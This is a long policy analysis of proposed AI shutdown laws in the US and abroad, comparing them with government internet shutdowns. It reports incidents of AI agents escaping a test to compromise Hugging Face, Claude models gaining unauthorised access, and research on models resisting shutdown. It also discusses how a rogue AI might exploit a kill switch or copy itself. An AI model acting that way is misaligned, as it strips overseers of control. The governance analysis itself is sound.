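Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing means of stopping the system was mostly technical for agents and systems that caused physical harm, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The percentages are rough because they rely on the language models' judgments about what people could have done, but they suggest that a law would miss many cases if it only required an off-switch or only let officials order its use.

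### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Its bipartisan sponsors cited the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

Lieu's bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not apply to a laboratory that kept its only model entirely to itself, however dangerous the model was. It probably would not apply to the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario either, because the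 firm would earn too little. It also would not apply to the data centre the firm rented from, unless the data centre sold access to such models too.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider, though not necessarily adopt, a graduated approach in which a company might first slow the model, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

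The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
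- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires anyone to suffer harm. The fourth could be very broad, since a coding assistant that ignored an instruction and did something else might fit its wording. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that removes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to them.

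The trigger may be too narrow in two other ways. The Secretary can't act on a warning, however credible, until an incident occurs. The exclusion for testing could also prevent action when a system breaks out of a test and reaches other people's computers, as happened with Hugging Face. The department could argue that the test ended once the system left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't settle this. Lieu's copy of the text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which may explain why the exclusion fits the incident poorly.

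The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The action ordered would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

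A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill doesn't forbid the court from pausing an order, and it sets no deadline for a ruling.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At that rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day.

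An emergency order would have no end date. The bill also sets no test for restarting a model, so a company that had repaired the fault would still need the Secretary to lift the order or a court to overturn it.

### Three clauses open to abuse

The first concerns individual users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service, even if it posed no risk of a covered incident. The Secretary could also include this measure in an emergency order. Developers write their own terms of service, which often forbid legal activity.

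Suppose a model interferes with a power company's equipment. The Secretary orders the developer to disable the faulty capability and, in the same order, to suspend a campaign group that might be breaching the terms of service. The developer could object that suspending the group is disproportionate to the incident. The group could not appeal under the bill, because only the company that received the order can. If the developer chose not to object in order to stay on good terms with the government, the group would need another legal basis for a challenge.

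The second clause requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year by rule. This is sensible because $100 million will buy more computing power as prices fall. But the Secretary may consider any factor the Secretary finds relevant, and could extend the law to much smaller companies without a vote in Congress. A Secretary could also rewrite the definitions to spare a favoured company. The annual update does not cover the definition of an incident, so Congress would keep control of that trigger.

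The third is an exemption from federal, state, local and tribal disclosure laws for nonpublic information that companies submit. Developers have good reasons to want this, since an incident report might reveal trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could use. But the exemption would also hide reports showing how often models misbehaved, or that an incident had been too minor to justify an order. The exemption does not cover the Secretary's reasoning, but the bill does not require the department to publish its orders, and officials could try to withhold them under the exemptions that kept most of SOP 303 secret. Users would at least learn of an order if the company notified them.

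### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

On the same day as Lieu's bill, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties. Most of it concerns transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and a developer's internal use as well as public access, so it could stop a model before release. Lieu's bill gives no power over training.

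The Secretary could act before an incident, but the threatened harm would have to be much greater than in Lieu's bill. A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve certain conduct, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user. Lawful activity by the federal government would not count.

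A provisional order would need only a preliminary basis and could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided the risk was too urgent. To continue, the Secretary would have to make a full finding and issue a final order, which could last up to 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

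No court could halt a provisional order before the final one. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the officer who conducted it. A provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June outage. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, a court might never examine the reasons for it.

In other ways the July text is more favourable to developers than Lieu's bill. An order would have to state its factual basis, the steps that would remove the risk and the criteria for lifting the order, and the Secretary would have to withdraw it once the developer met those criteria. But the order would apply by default to modified versions of the model and to models trained on it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who knowingly and wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

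The July text would also make this procedure the government's only way to suspend a frontier developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. Neither Lieu's bill nor the old S. 3480 restricted existing powers in this way. The restriction might not have prevented the June order, because Commerce relied on the risk of foreign military-intelligence use and could have argued that this was a separate ground.

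Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new bill still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, although one aim of the July bill was to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

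### From emergency orders to prior approval

By the autumn, legislators were proposing to let the government stop models before release as well as in an emergency. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite Senate bill S. 5417 among recent proposals to require kill switches.

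Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The Act is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described its shutdown power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

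Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills but object that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The emergency halting power would start almost immediately, so the Commerce Secretary could stop models well before most of the new standards and testing existed to guide that decision. The sponsors may reasonably think an emergency can't wait for the rest of the system, but the first orders would depend heavily on the Secretary's own judgment.

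Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could then keep a model off the market by withholding approval, without having to prove an emergency. This reduces the need for sudden shutdowns that disrupt existing customers. But it also lets officials pressure a company less visibly, since a delayed approval may attract much less attention than an order that takes a popular model offline.

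As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals was law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

### California, Britain and the European Union

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to maintain the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom changed direction on 18 September 2026, when he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Perez finds that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but do not give officials the power to stop a running system.

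That month the British government rejected the kill switch, which supporters had proposed as an amendment. The headline of Hale's report quotes the objection that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". Britain can't switch off machines in another country, but it could order a data centre on its own territory to stop running a model, or tell internet providers to block one. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on a national switch than against having one.

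The European Union already has a narrower rule. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. This requires only the ability to stop a system, and Perez points out that such rules rarely specify who may do so, when, or who is responsible if nobody does. A safe state can also be hard to define. For example, an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

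A South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez surveyed 40 laws, rules and other governance documents in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a shutdown or what evidence to preserve.

### The case for and against the bills

Lieu argues that his bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all campaign on AI risks, have endorsed the bill. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs argues more broadly for the SAFE AI Act, saying that AI companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Some people in the industry are also open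 to the idea, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in September suggested mandatory kill switches for AI systems.

Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch would be trivial to build, companies have little incentive to use it, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. This may be the best reason for involving the government. A legal order would take the decision away from the people who stand to lose most from a false alarm, though it would not remove the cost. Officials might not judge the danger any better, since they have political interests of their own and usually know less about the system.

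Others doubt that a switch would work when people most needed it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, imagines an AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of its own servers. The piece argues that a kill switch would not solve that problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures instead. Colgan and colleagues' scenario supports the first claim, because a developer's switch does nothing to copies it can't reach.

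But a switch can be useful even if it can't stop the worst imaginable AI. Many incidents will probably involve a hosted model that its developer can still control, and Vermeer thinks local measures could have dealt with the incidents so far. The objection that a switch creates new risks is stronger. Hospitals or electricity companies that rely on a model could fail if it were switched off, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could cause that deliberately. Lieu's bill partly accounts for this by requiring the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the option of moving users to backup systems, when it writes the rules.

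Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is an "ecosystem of actions" to stop, isolate or safely limit a system, and that it is useless unless companies have decided in advance how to respond. Dylan Baker, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the metaphor of a single switch is misleading. Their objections apply more to the name of Lieu's bill than to its contents, since the bill covers several kinds of intervention. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Lieu's bill requires developers to prepare, but not the data centres, network carriers and electricity companies that might have to act if a developer could not.

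Frazier complains that kill-switch proposals are too vague. That is a little unfair to the July bills on who would give the order, since each names an official. But together the bills would give Homeland Security and Commerce overlapping powers with different triggers, and a developer might not know which department to deal with. Frazier's criticism is strongest on when an order is justified, especially under Lieu's loosely worded loss-of-control trigger.

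Public anxiety makes some kind of law more likely. A September poll that Frazier cites found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. These results do not show support for any particular shutdown power. President Trump has suggested that a way to stop AI already exists, telling reporters that "we always have something to stop them", according to Axios. If he meant a technical control over every advanced model, his claim is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's view that a global shutdown would be almost impossible.

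## Where the comparison between networks and AI models holds and where it fails

A shutdown order works much the same way for a network and a hosted AI model. An official tells a few companies to stop providing a service, and the public loses access to it. But governments usually cut networks because of what people do with them, while they may shut down a model because the model itself is dangerous. The damage, the likely victims and the number of countries affected also differ. Some of these differences make an AI shutdown power easier to justify, but others make it easier to abuse.

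### One product or everyone's speech

A nationwide blackout stops nearly all online communication, from bank transfers to air-raid alerts. The June order removed two models. Anthropic kept its others running, customers could turn to its competitors, and people could still message each other, organise and report abuse. The closest network precedent is therefore a platform block, such as Nigeria's ban on Twitter.

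Most users of a banned AI model would find another, so shutting down one model is less harmful than shutting down a network, but also easier to keep in place. A government that banned a model might feel little pressure to bring it back. Platform blocks similarly tend to last much longer than national internet blackouts.

Substitutes help only if the order does not cover them too. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and more than a billion now use AI. An order against every model above a certain level of ability would affect far more of these users than the June order did and leave them with only weaker models.

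### When the model is the danger

Egypt's officials feared the protesters who used the network, whereas AI agents can themselves do harm that no user asked for. Perez recounts that during an OpenAI test in July, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds three incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies after a vendor mistakenly gave the models internet access.

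Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in a share prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

A model might also resist a shutdown, which a network can't do, although a network's users can work around one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems resisted shutdown. The paper separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A shutdown order could help only while regaining control is still possible. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing now in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack.

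All this strengthens the case for a power that officials can use quickly, since advance warning might give an AI system time to copy itself, but it doesn't justify every use of that power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted in June because of what people might get Fable 5 to do, not because it had escaped. Governments use the same reasoning when they cut networks, denying everyone the service because some users may do harm. If a law set the same terms for orders against runaway AI and orders against ordinary misuse, officials could cite the danger of a runaway system to justify an order against misuse.

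To act quickly, officials also need to know whom to order. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Officials who want to cut off a district rarely have this problem, because they know which operators serve it.

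### Copies beyond the developer's control

Six companies dominated Egypt's internet, much as a handful of developers control the leading closed models. The resemblance ends once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, because an order to the developer then stops only the model on its own machines. Officials could make websites remove the files, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that the spread of models could make controlling them impossible.

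The June order had a similar limit, even without a leak. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit, so removing Fable 5 did not eliminate that ability.

Open weights make a shutdown power less useful in an emergency but also harder to abuse, because a government can't take a published model away from the public by threatening its developer. Developers that keep control of their models are the easiest to shut down, which could make publishing the weights more attractive.

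To reach the copies, a government would have to control computers instead. Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list measures such as tracking chips, inspecting data centres and, in some circumstances, restricting home computers. They consider chip tracking and data-centre inspections technically ready. They place models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful, at the lowest of their three levels of readiness. They acknowledge that such measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". Controls on computing would also affect people who had never used the dangerous model, so they would raise many of the same concerns as network shutdowns.

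### One country's order, worldwide effect

A national blackout mostly hurts people in the country whose government ordered it, and they can sometimes punish that government, as Nepalis did in 2025. The June order cut off access to two models worldwide. Foreign users couldn't vote against the officials responsible, and Washington refused even Britain's request for an exemption. Officials have less reason to keep an order short when much of the harm falls on foreigners.

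The United States may lose some of this reach by using it. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to domestic models, although Europe has no real alternative to the American ones. The Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* compares the order to US controls on chipmaking equipment, which it says were pushing Samsung and SK Hynix to approve Chinese suppliers for their factories in China. If AI customers react the same way, each order will leave Washington able to stop fewer of the models people use. Even people who worry mainly about dangerous AI therefore have a reason to want the power kept for real emergencies.

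### Pressure on a company

Shutting down an AI model does little to silence a crowd, but it is an effective way to hurt the company that runs it. Governments have also used their power over networks against particular companies. Iraq cut off Korek Telecom over alleged debts, and Saudi Arabia blocked free calling apps, reportedly because they cost phone companies revenue. A shutdown aimed at one AI developer especially helps its rivals, because the developer's customers may switch to them immediately.

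In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). It also warns that the government's actions and attitudes towards the company could cause disruption and lost revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). These warnings show that the company expects political disputes to affect how officials treat it, but they don't show that the June order was retaliation.

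When Lutnick lifted the order, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). He may have meant only better protection against hacking, but the phrase could also cover what a model tells people about a war or an election. If officials used the threat of a shutdown to change those answers, they could influence millions of people without causing a measurable outage. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

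Amazon's role shows how a competitor might use the shutdown power. The June order came only a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon itself is unlikely to have used the power this way, because it had invested in Anthropic and had a lot to lose. According to Fortune, Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. A rival with no stake in Anthropic would have much more reason to exaggerate a flaw.

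Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order. Perez reports that OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 was based on voluntary agreements and that the company complied under protest.

### The government as a customer

Governments that cut networks often keep their own connections. Operators in Togo reportedly had orders to keep the government connected in 2017, and Iran gave state bodies unfiltered access in 2026. An AI developer could make such an exception even more easily by leaving one customer's account running.

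In June the government did not exempt itself at first, and even the National Security Agency was affected. That gave officials a reason to end the outage, although no public evidence shows that it influenced them. Exempting the government would remove that reason, but the case for an exemption is stronger with AI than with most network shutdowns, because the model that helps an attacker find software flaws can also help the government repair them.

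When the government is also a customer, officials have another motive to use the power. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. A government that can suspend a supplier's main product has a strong advantage in such negotiations, even if it never mentions the power.

### What eighteen days cost

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year when it released Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The table uses that figure to estimate what the June outage cost the company, with the illustrative assumption that the two suspended models would have earned a tenth of its revenue.

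The new models cost $50 per million output tokens (small chunks of text) and the older Opus models cost $25, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Customers who moved the same work to Opus would have paid about half as much. For comparison, the last row applies Deloitte's 2016 estimate for highly connected countries to a US population of about 340 million.

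| What stops for 18 days | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's business | $47 billion ÷ 365 × 18 | $2.3 billion |
| Two models, and customers buy nothing instead | 10% of $2.3 billion | $232 million |
| Two models, and customers move to Opus | Half of $232 million | $116 million |
| The internet across the United States | $23.6 million × 34 groups of 10 million × 18 | $14.4 billion |

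The comparison is rough because the first three rows measure one company's revenue and the last measures national output. Customers may also lose more than they would have paid. Even if Anthropic had lost all its revenue for 18 days, the loss would have been about a sixth of the estimate for a national blackout. If customers moved to Opus, it would have been less than 1% of that estimate. None of these figures includes missed emergency alerts or delayed medical care, which would make a blackout look worse.

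FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also found little effect on revenue. Both before and after the order, it predicted that Anthropic's annualized revenue would be about $93 billion by May 2027. But it saw a greater risk of a bad outcome after the order. It cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered the bottom of its range for the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. After Lutnick lifted the order, it raised the bottom of that range to about $720 billion.

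Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the date FutureSearch had thought most likely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. That quarter began just as access returned, so the slowdown is weak evidence of lasting damage.

The order thus threatened Anthropic's owners more than its customers. It also came at a sensitive time, since the company had confidentially filed for its listing earlier that month (Fortune, 2026). A shutdown that does little harm to the public will provoke little opposition, but the threat of one can still make a company give in.

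### Shutting down the internet to stop an AI

The two kinds of shutdown meet if a government cuts networks to contain an AI system. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, considers whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice and without other countries' help. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread, or soon will, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer examines three methods:

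- **Withdrawing routes**, as Egypt's providers did. The United States would need control of nearly all the world's largest backbone networks, most of which are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically undo it.
- **Disabling the root name servers**, which sit at the top of the internet's naming system. This looks more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day.
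- **Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables**. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Disabling the name servers might hurt people more than the AI, because people rely on website names, while a capable AI system could use numeric addresses directly. Vermeer also points out that any of these methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached and coordinate that work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems that run power and water.

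Vermeer concludes that existing global measures are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus on preventing one. The study is preliminary and does not cover narrower steps, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, so it gives little reason to reject them. Those steps might well be enough against a less capable system.

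The history of internet shutdowns also suggests that governments could use the threat of a rogue AI as an excuse for a blackout. The excuse would be convenient because outsiders would find it hard to check and officials could claim that publishing their evidence would help the AI. A government with a central gateway and a domestic network, such as Iran's, could act on it much more easily than the United States could.

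### The switch as a security weakness

Bruce Schneier objected to an internet kill switch partly because it would give attackers a new target. Vermeer's account of BGPsec, a security extension for internet routing, shows how a protective measure can do this. BGPsec uses digital certificates to check that route announcements are genuine. The certificates depend on five regional registries, and someone who coerced a registry or stole its keys could forge announcements. An attacker could also revoke a large network's certificates to make other networks that use BGPsec ignore its routes. Few networks use BGPsec so far, which limits the damage such an attack could do.

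A compulsory AI switch could have the same weakness. Someone who stole the right credentials, bribed an employee or impersonated an official could stop a model that hospitals relied on. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI system watching its agents. An attacker might trigger such a shutdown just by making harmless behaviour look severe. A rogue AI could also exploit a switch. Vermeer discusses self-copying programs that would compete with such an AI for computing power, and suggests that a kill switch in them might be optional, partly because the AI could find and use it.

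But developers can already switch off the models they host. Anthropic did so within hours in June, though no law had required it to build that ability. A duty to maintain and test the ability adds fairly little risk if control stays inside the company. The risk grows if a government office can operate the switch directly, or if a single signal can stop chips in every data centre. The security objection is a good reason to reject those designs, but a weaker reason to oppose any requirement that developers be able to stop their models.

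### Why the precedent may mislead

Records of internet shutdowns capture only one kind of mistake, because KeepItOn counts the networks that governments cut and not the dangers they failed to stop. A working network seldom endangers anyone by itself. With AI, however, failing to act could be the worse mistake, because a developer can restore a wrongly suspended model, but it may be impossible to recapture an AI system that has spread. As an example of failing to act, Perez describes a man who was trapped on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later.

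Waiting for proof may also take too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) argues that the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI could take years to build, so governments should start building them before they agree on whether to use them. Barnett and colleagues add that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusive measures, and might be impossible.

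This is a convincing case for being able to stop models and for legal authority over systems that have escaped or are resisting control, but a much less convincing one for broad discretion to order shutdowns. Unnecessary shutdown orders can make real emergencies harder to handle, because developers who expect a shutdown over every minor flaw may stop looking for flaws or reporting them. Customers may also move to developers that take fewer precautions.

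### Why it is still a warning

The precedent concerns how officials use shutdown powers, so it doesn't depend on networks and models being similar technologies. In many countries, officials have been able to order a few dependent companies to stop a service, under vague rules and without first asking a judge. They have often cut off more than the danger required, and later found new reasons to do it again. The June order already had several of these faults, even though it was issued in a country with independent courts and a free press. It used a law written for another purpose, its evidence was secret, and it had no end date.

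However, this was a single order, and Lutnick lifted it within three weeks. The worst network shutdowns came from rulers fighting to stay in power, who would gain much less from switching off a chatbot. Myanmar is therefore a poor guide to what an American AI shutdown law would lead to. India is a better guide because it has an elected government and court review, yet its officials still kept shutdowns going for months and used an emergency power to stop exam cheating. Nothing about AI makes officials less likely to stretch a shutdown power in these ways. They may even be more likely to do so, because losing one model does the public little harm, and much of that harm falls on foreigners.

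## Which limits on a shutdown power have worked, and their form in AI law

Legal limits on network shutdowns have worked best when someone outside the government could enforce them quickly. India capped each order at 15 days, but officials kept shutdowns going for months by renewing their own orders. In Sudan, operators began restoring service within days after a judge ordered the arrest of their chief executives. AI law has few such limits so far, mainly because it contains few powers to stop a model.

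### What AI laws contain now

Of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed, seven have binding rules on stopping AI: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only three provide a way to stop a system that is already running. In the EU, that power belongs to the people who operate or oversee the system, and no public authority can order them to press the "stop" button. The European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and if the developer refuses, can impose a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's much narrower rule requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

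South Korea comes closer to having an emergency power. The head of any central government agency can require a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But no single agency is responsible, and Perez finds it hard to see how the arrangement could handle a real emergency. Elsewhere, the law often leaves the company to decide whether its own system is dangerous enough to stop. None of the instruments in force covers the servers, chips or electricity that a model depends on.

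Perez's incident data suggest that the missing powers matter, though less clearly for AI agents. Of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but the means were missing, 506 lacked legal authority. However, a coding rule automatically classed deepfakes and similar content as lacking authority. Among the most autonomous systems, 30 cases lacked the technology for a stop and only five lacked authority. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, so they are a poor guide to models in data centres.

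Perez proposes creating an emergency power and limiting it in the same law. Officials would have to give reasons for each order, which would lapse after a short period unless they showed again that it was necessary. The order would also specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. Anyone affected could get a prompt review. Governments have tried most of these limits on network shutdowns, with mixed results.

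### Defined harm and a judge's approval

Vague triggers have a bad record. India never defined a "public emergency", and its states came to use shutdowns against exam cheating. Evidence that precise triggers work is much more limited, because governments have rarely adopted them. The best American attempt at one, S. 3480, never became law. Emergency law in the United States often leaves the trigger vague. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency, require specific findings or provide for judicial review, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

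An AI law could allow a shutdown only when a listed serious harm is happening or about to happen and evidence links it to the model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to this. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 would probably not have met that text's threshold for a final order, at least if Anthropic was right that other models could write the same exploit. But a threshold restrains an official only if someone else can check whether the facts meet it.

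California tries to have that check done first by requiring officials to get a judge's order before they cut phone service, except in emergencies. It's hard to know how well this has worked, since a shutdown that officials never request leaves no record. The exception is a weak point, because officials nearly always believe, or say, that the matter is urgent. An AI law could require an official who used the exception to go to a judge within 48 hours, and the shutdown order would lapse if the judge refused to confirm it. None of the procedures in the July bills includes a judge at this stage.

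### Orders that people can read and that end

Requiring the government to publish its shutdown orders has been one of India's more successful limits. It didn't restore fast internet to Kashmir, but it gave later challengers orders to contest in court.

The July FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The Secretary could redact sensitive passages but would have to explain what kind of information was missing and why. Provisional orders come first and may be the only orders issued. They would go to congressional committees within three days but would not have to be published. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. A better rule would require officials to publish every order within a few days, including the harm they fear and the evidence for it, and let them withhold only details that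 would help an attacker.

Expiry dates have done little to limit shutdown powers where the same officials could renew the order indefinitely. S. 3480 would have avoided this by requiring Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. Requiring Congress to vote to continue a power limits it far more than allowing Congress to vote to end it. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency the president wants to continue, which Justice Neil Gorsuch called "a one-way ratchet".

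The July FRONTIER Act shares a weakness with Indian law, since it does not cap renewals of a final order. It is stricter about provisional orders, because the Secretary could not issue a second one against much the same activity unless the facts were materially different. An AI law could combine this restriction on repeat orders with a cap on their total duration, perhaps 30 days, after which only a court or Congress could extend the order.

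A shutdown power needs a separate rule for restarting. After the 2005 phone outage in New York's road tunnels, the federal wireless procedure put one office in charge of restoring service, but it has no confirmed use by which to judge it. An AI developer needs to know what to fix. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it could apply to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would still decide whether the developer had met the conditions, and an independent tester would have less reason than the Secretary to keep finding new faults.

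### Courts and the right to object

Courts have a much better record of limiting shutdowns than committees of officials, but only when they act quickly and have power over the telecom companies. India's central government can't say how many orders its review committees have overturned. The Gauhati High Court made Assam restore the internet after nine days, while the ECOWAS Court took almost two years to rule on Senegal's shutdown.

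Judges can also be too deferential. In 2020 India's Supreme Court set out demanding principles and then left Kashmir's 2G limit in place because of terrorism. An American court might do the same if the government cited secret evidence about hacking. An AI law should therefore give judges access to that evidence and set them a deadline. The July FRONTIER Act would require the trial court to set a timetable within ten days of a lawsuit, but a developer could not bring an ordinary challenge until the Secretary issued a final order.

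The right to disclose an order is useful even before a court rules. Telenor could safely publish the junta's orders in Myanmar for only two weeks, but people in the United States learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it the same day. Neither July bill would forbid a developer from announcing another order, but neither expressly protects such an announcement. A law could let a company immediately disclose an order's existence and stated reasons, and bar officials from punishing it for doing so. Some companies would still stay quiet to protect their relationship with the government.

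### Narrower orders, equal treatment and a single route

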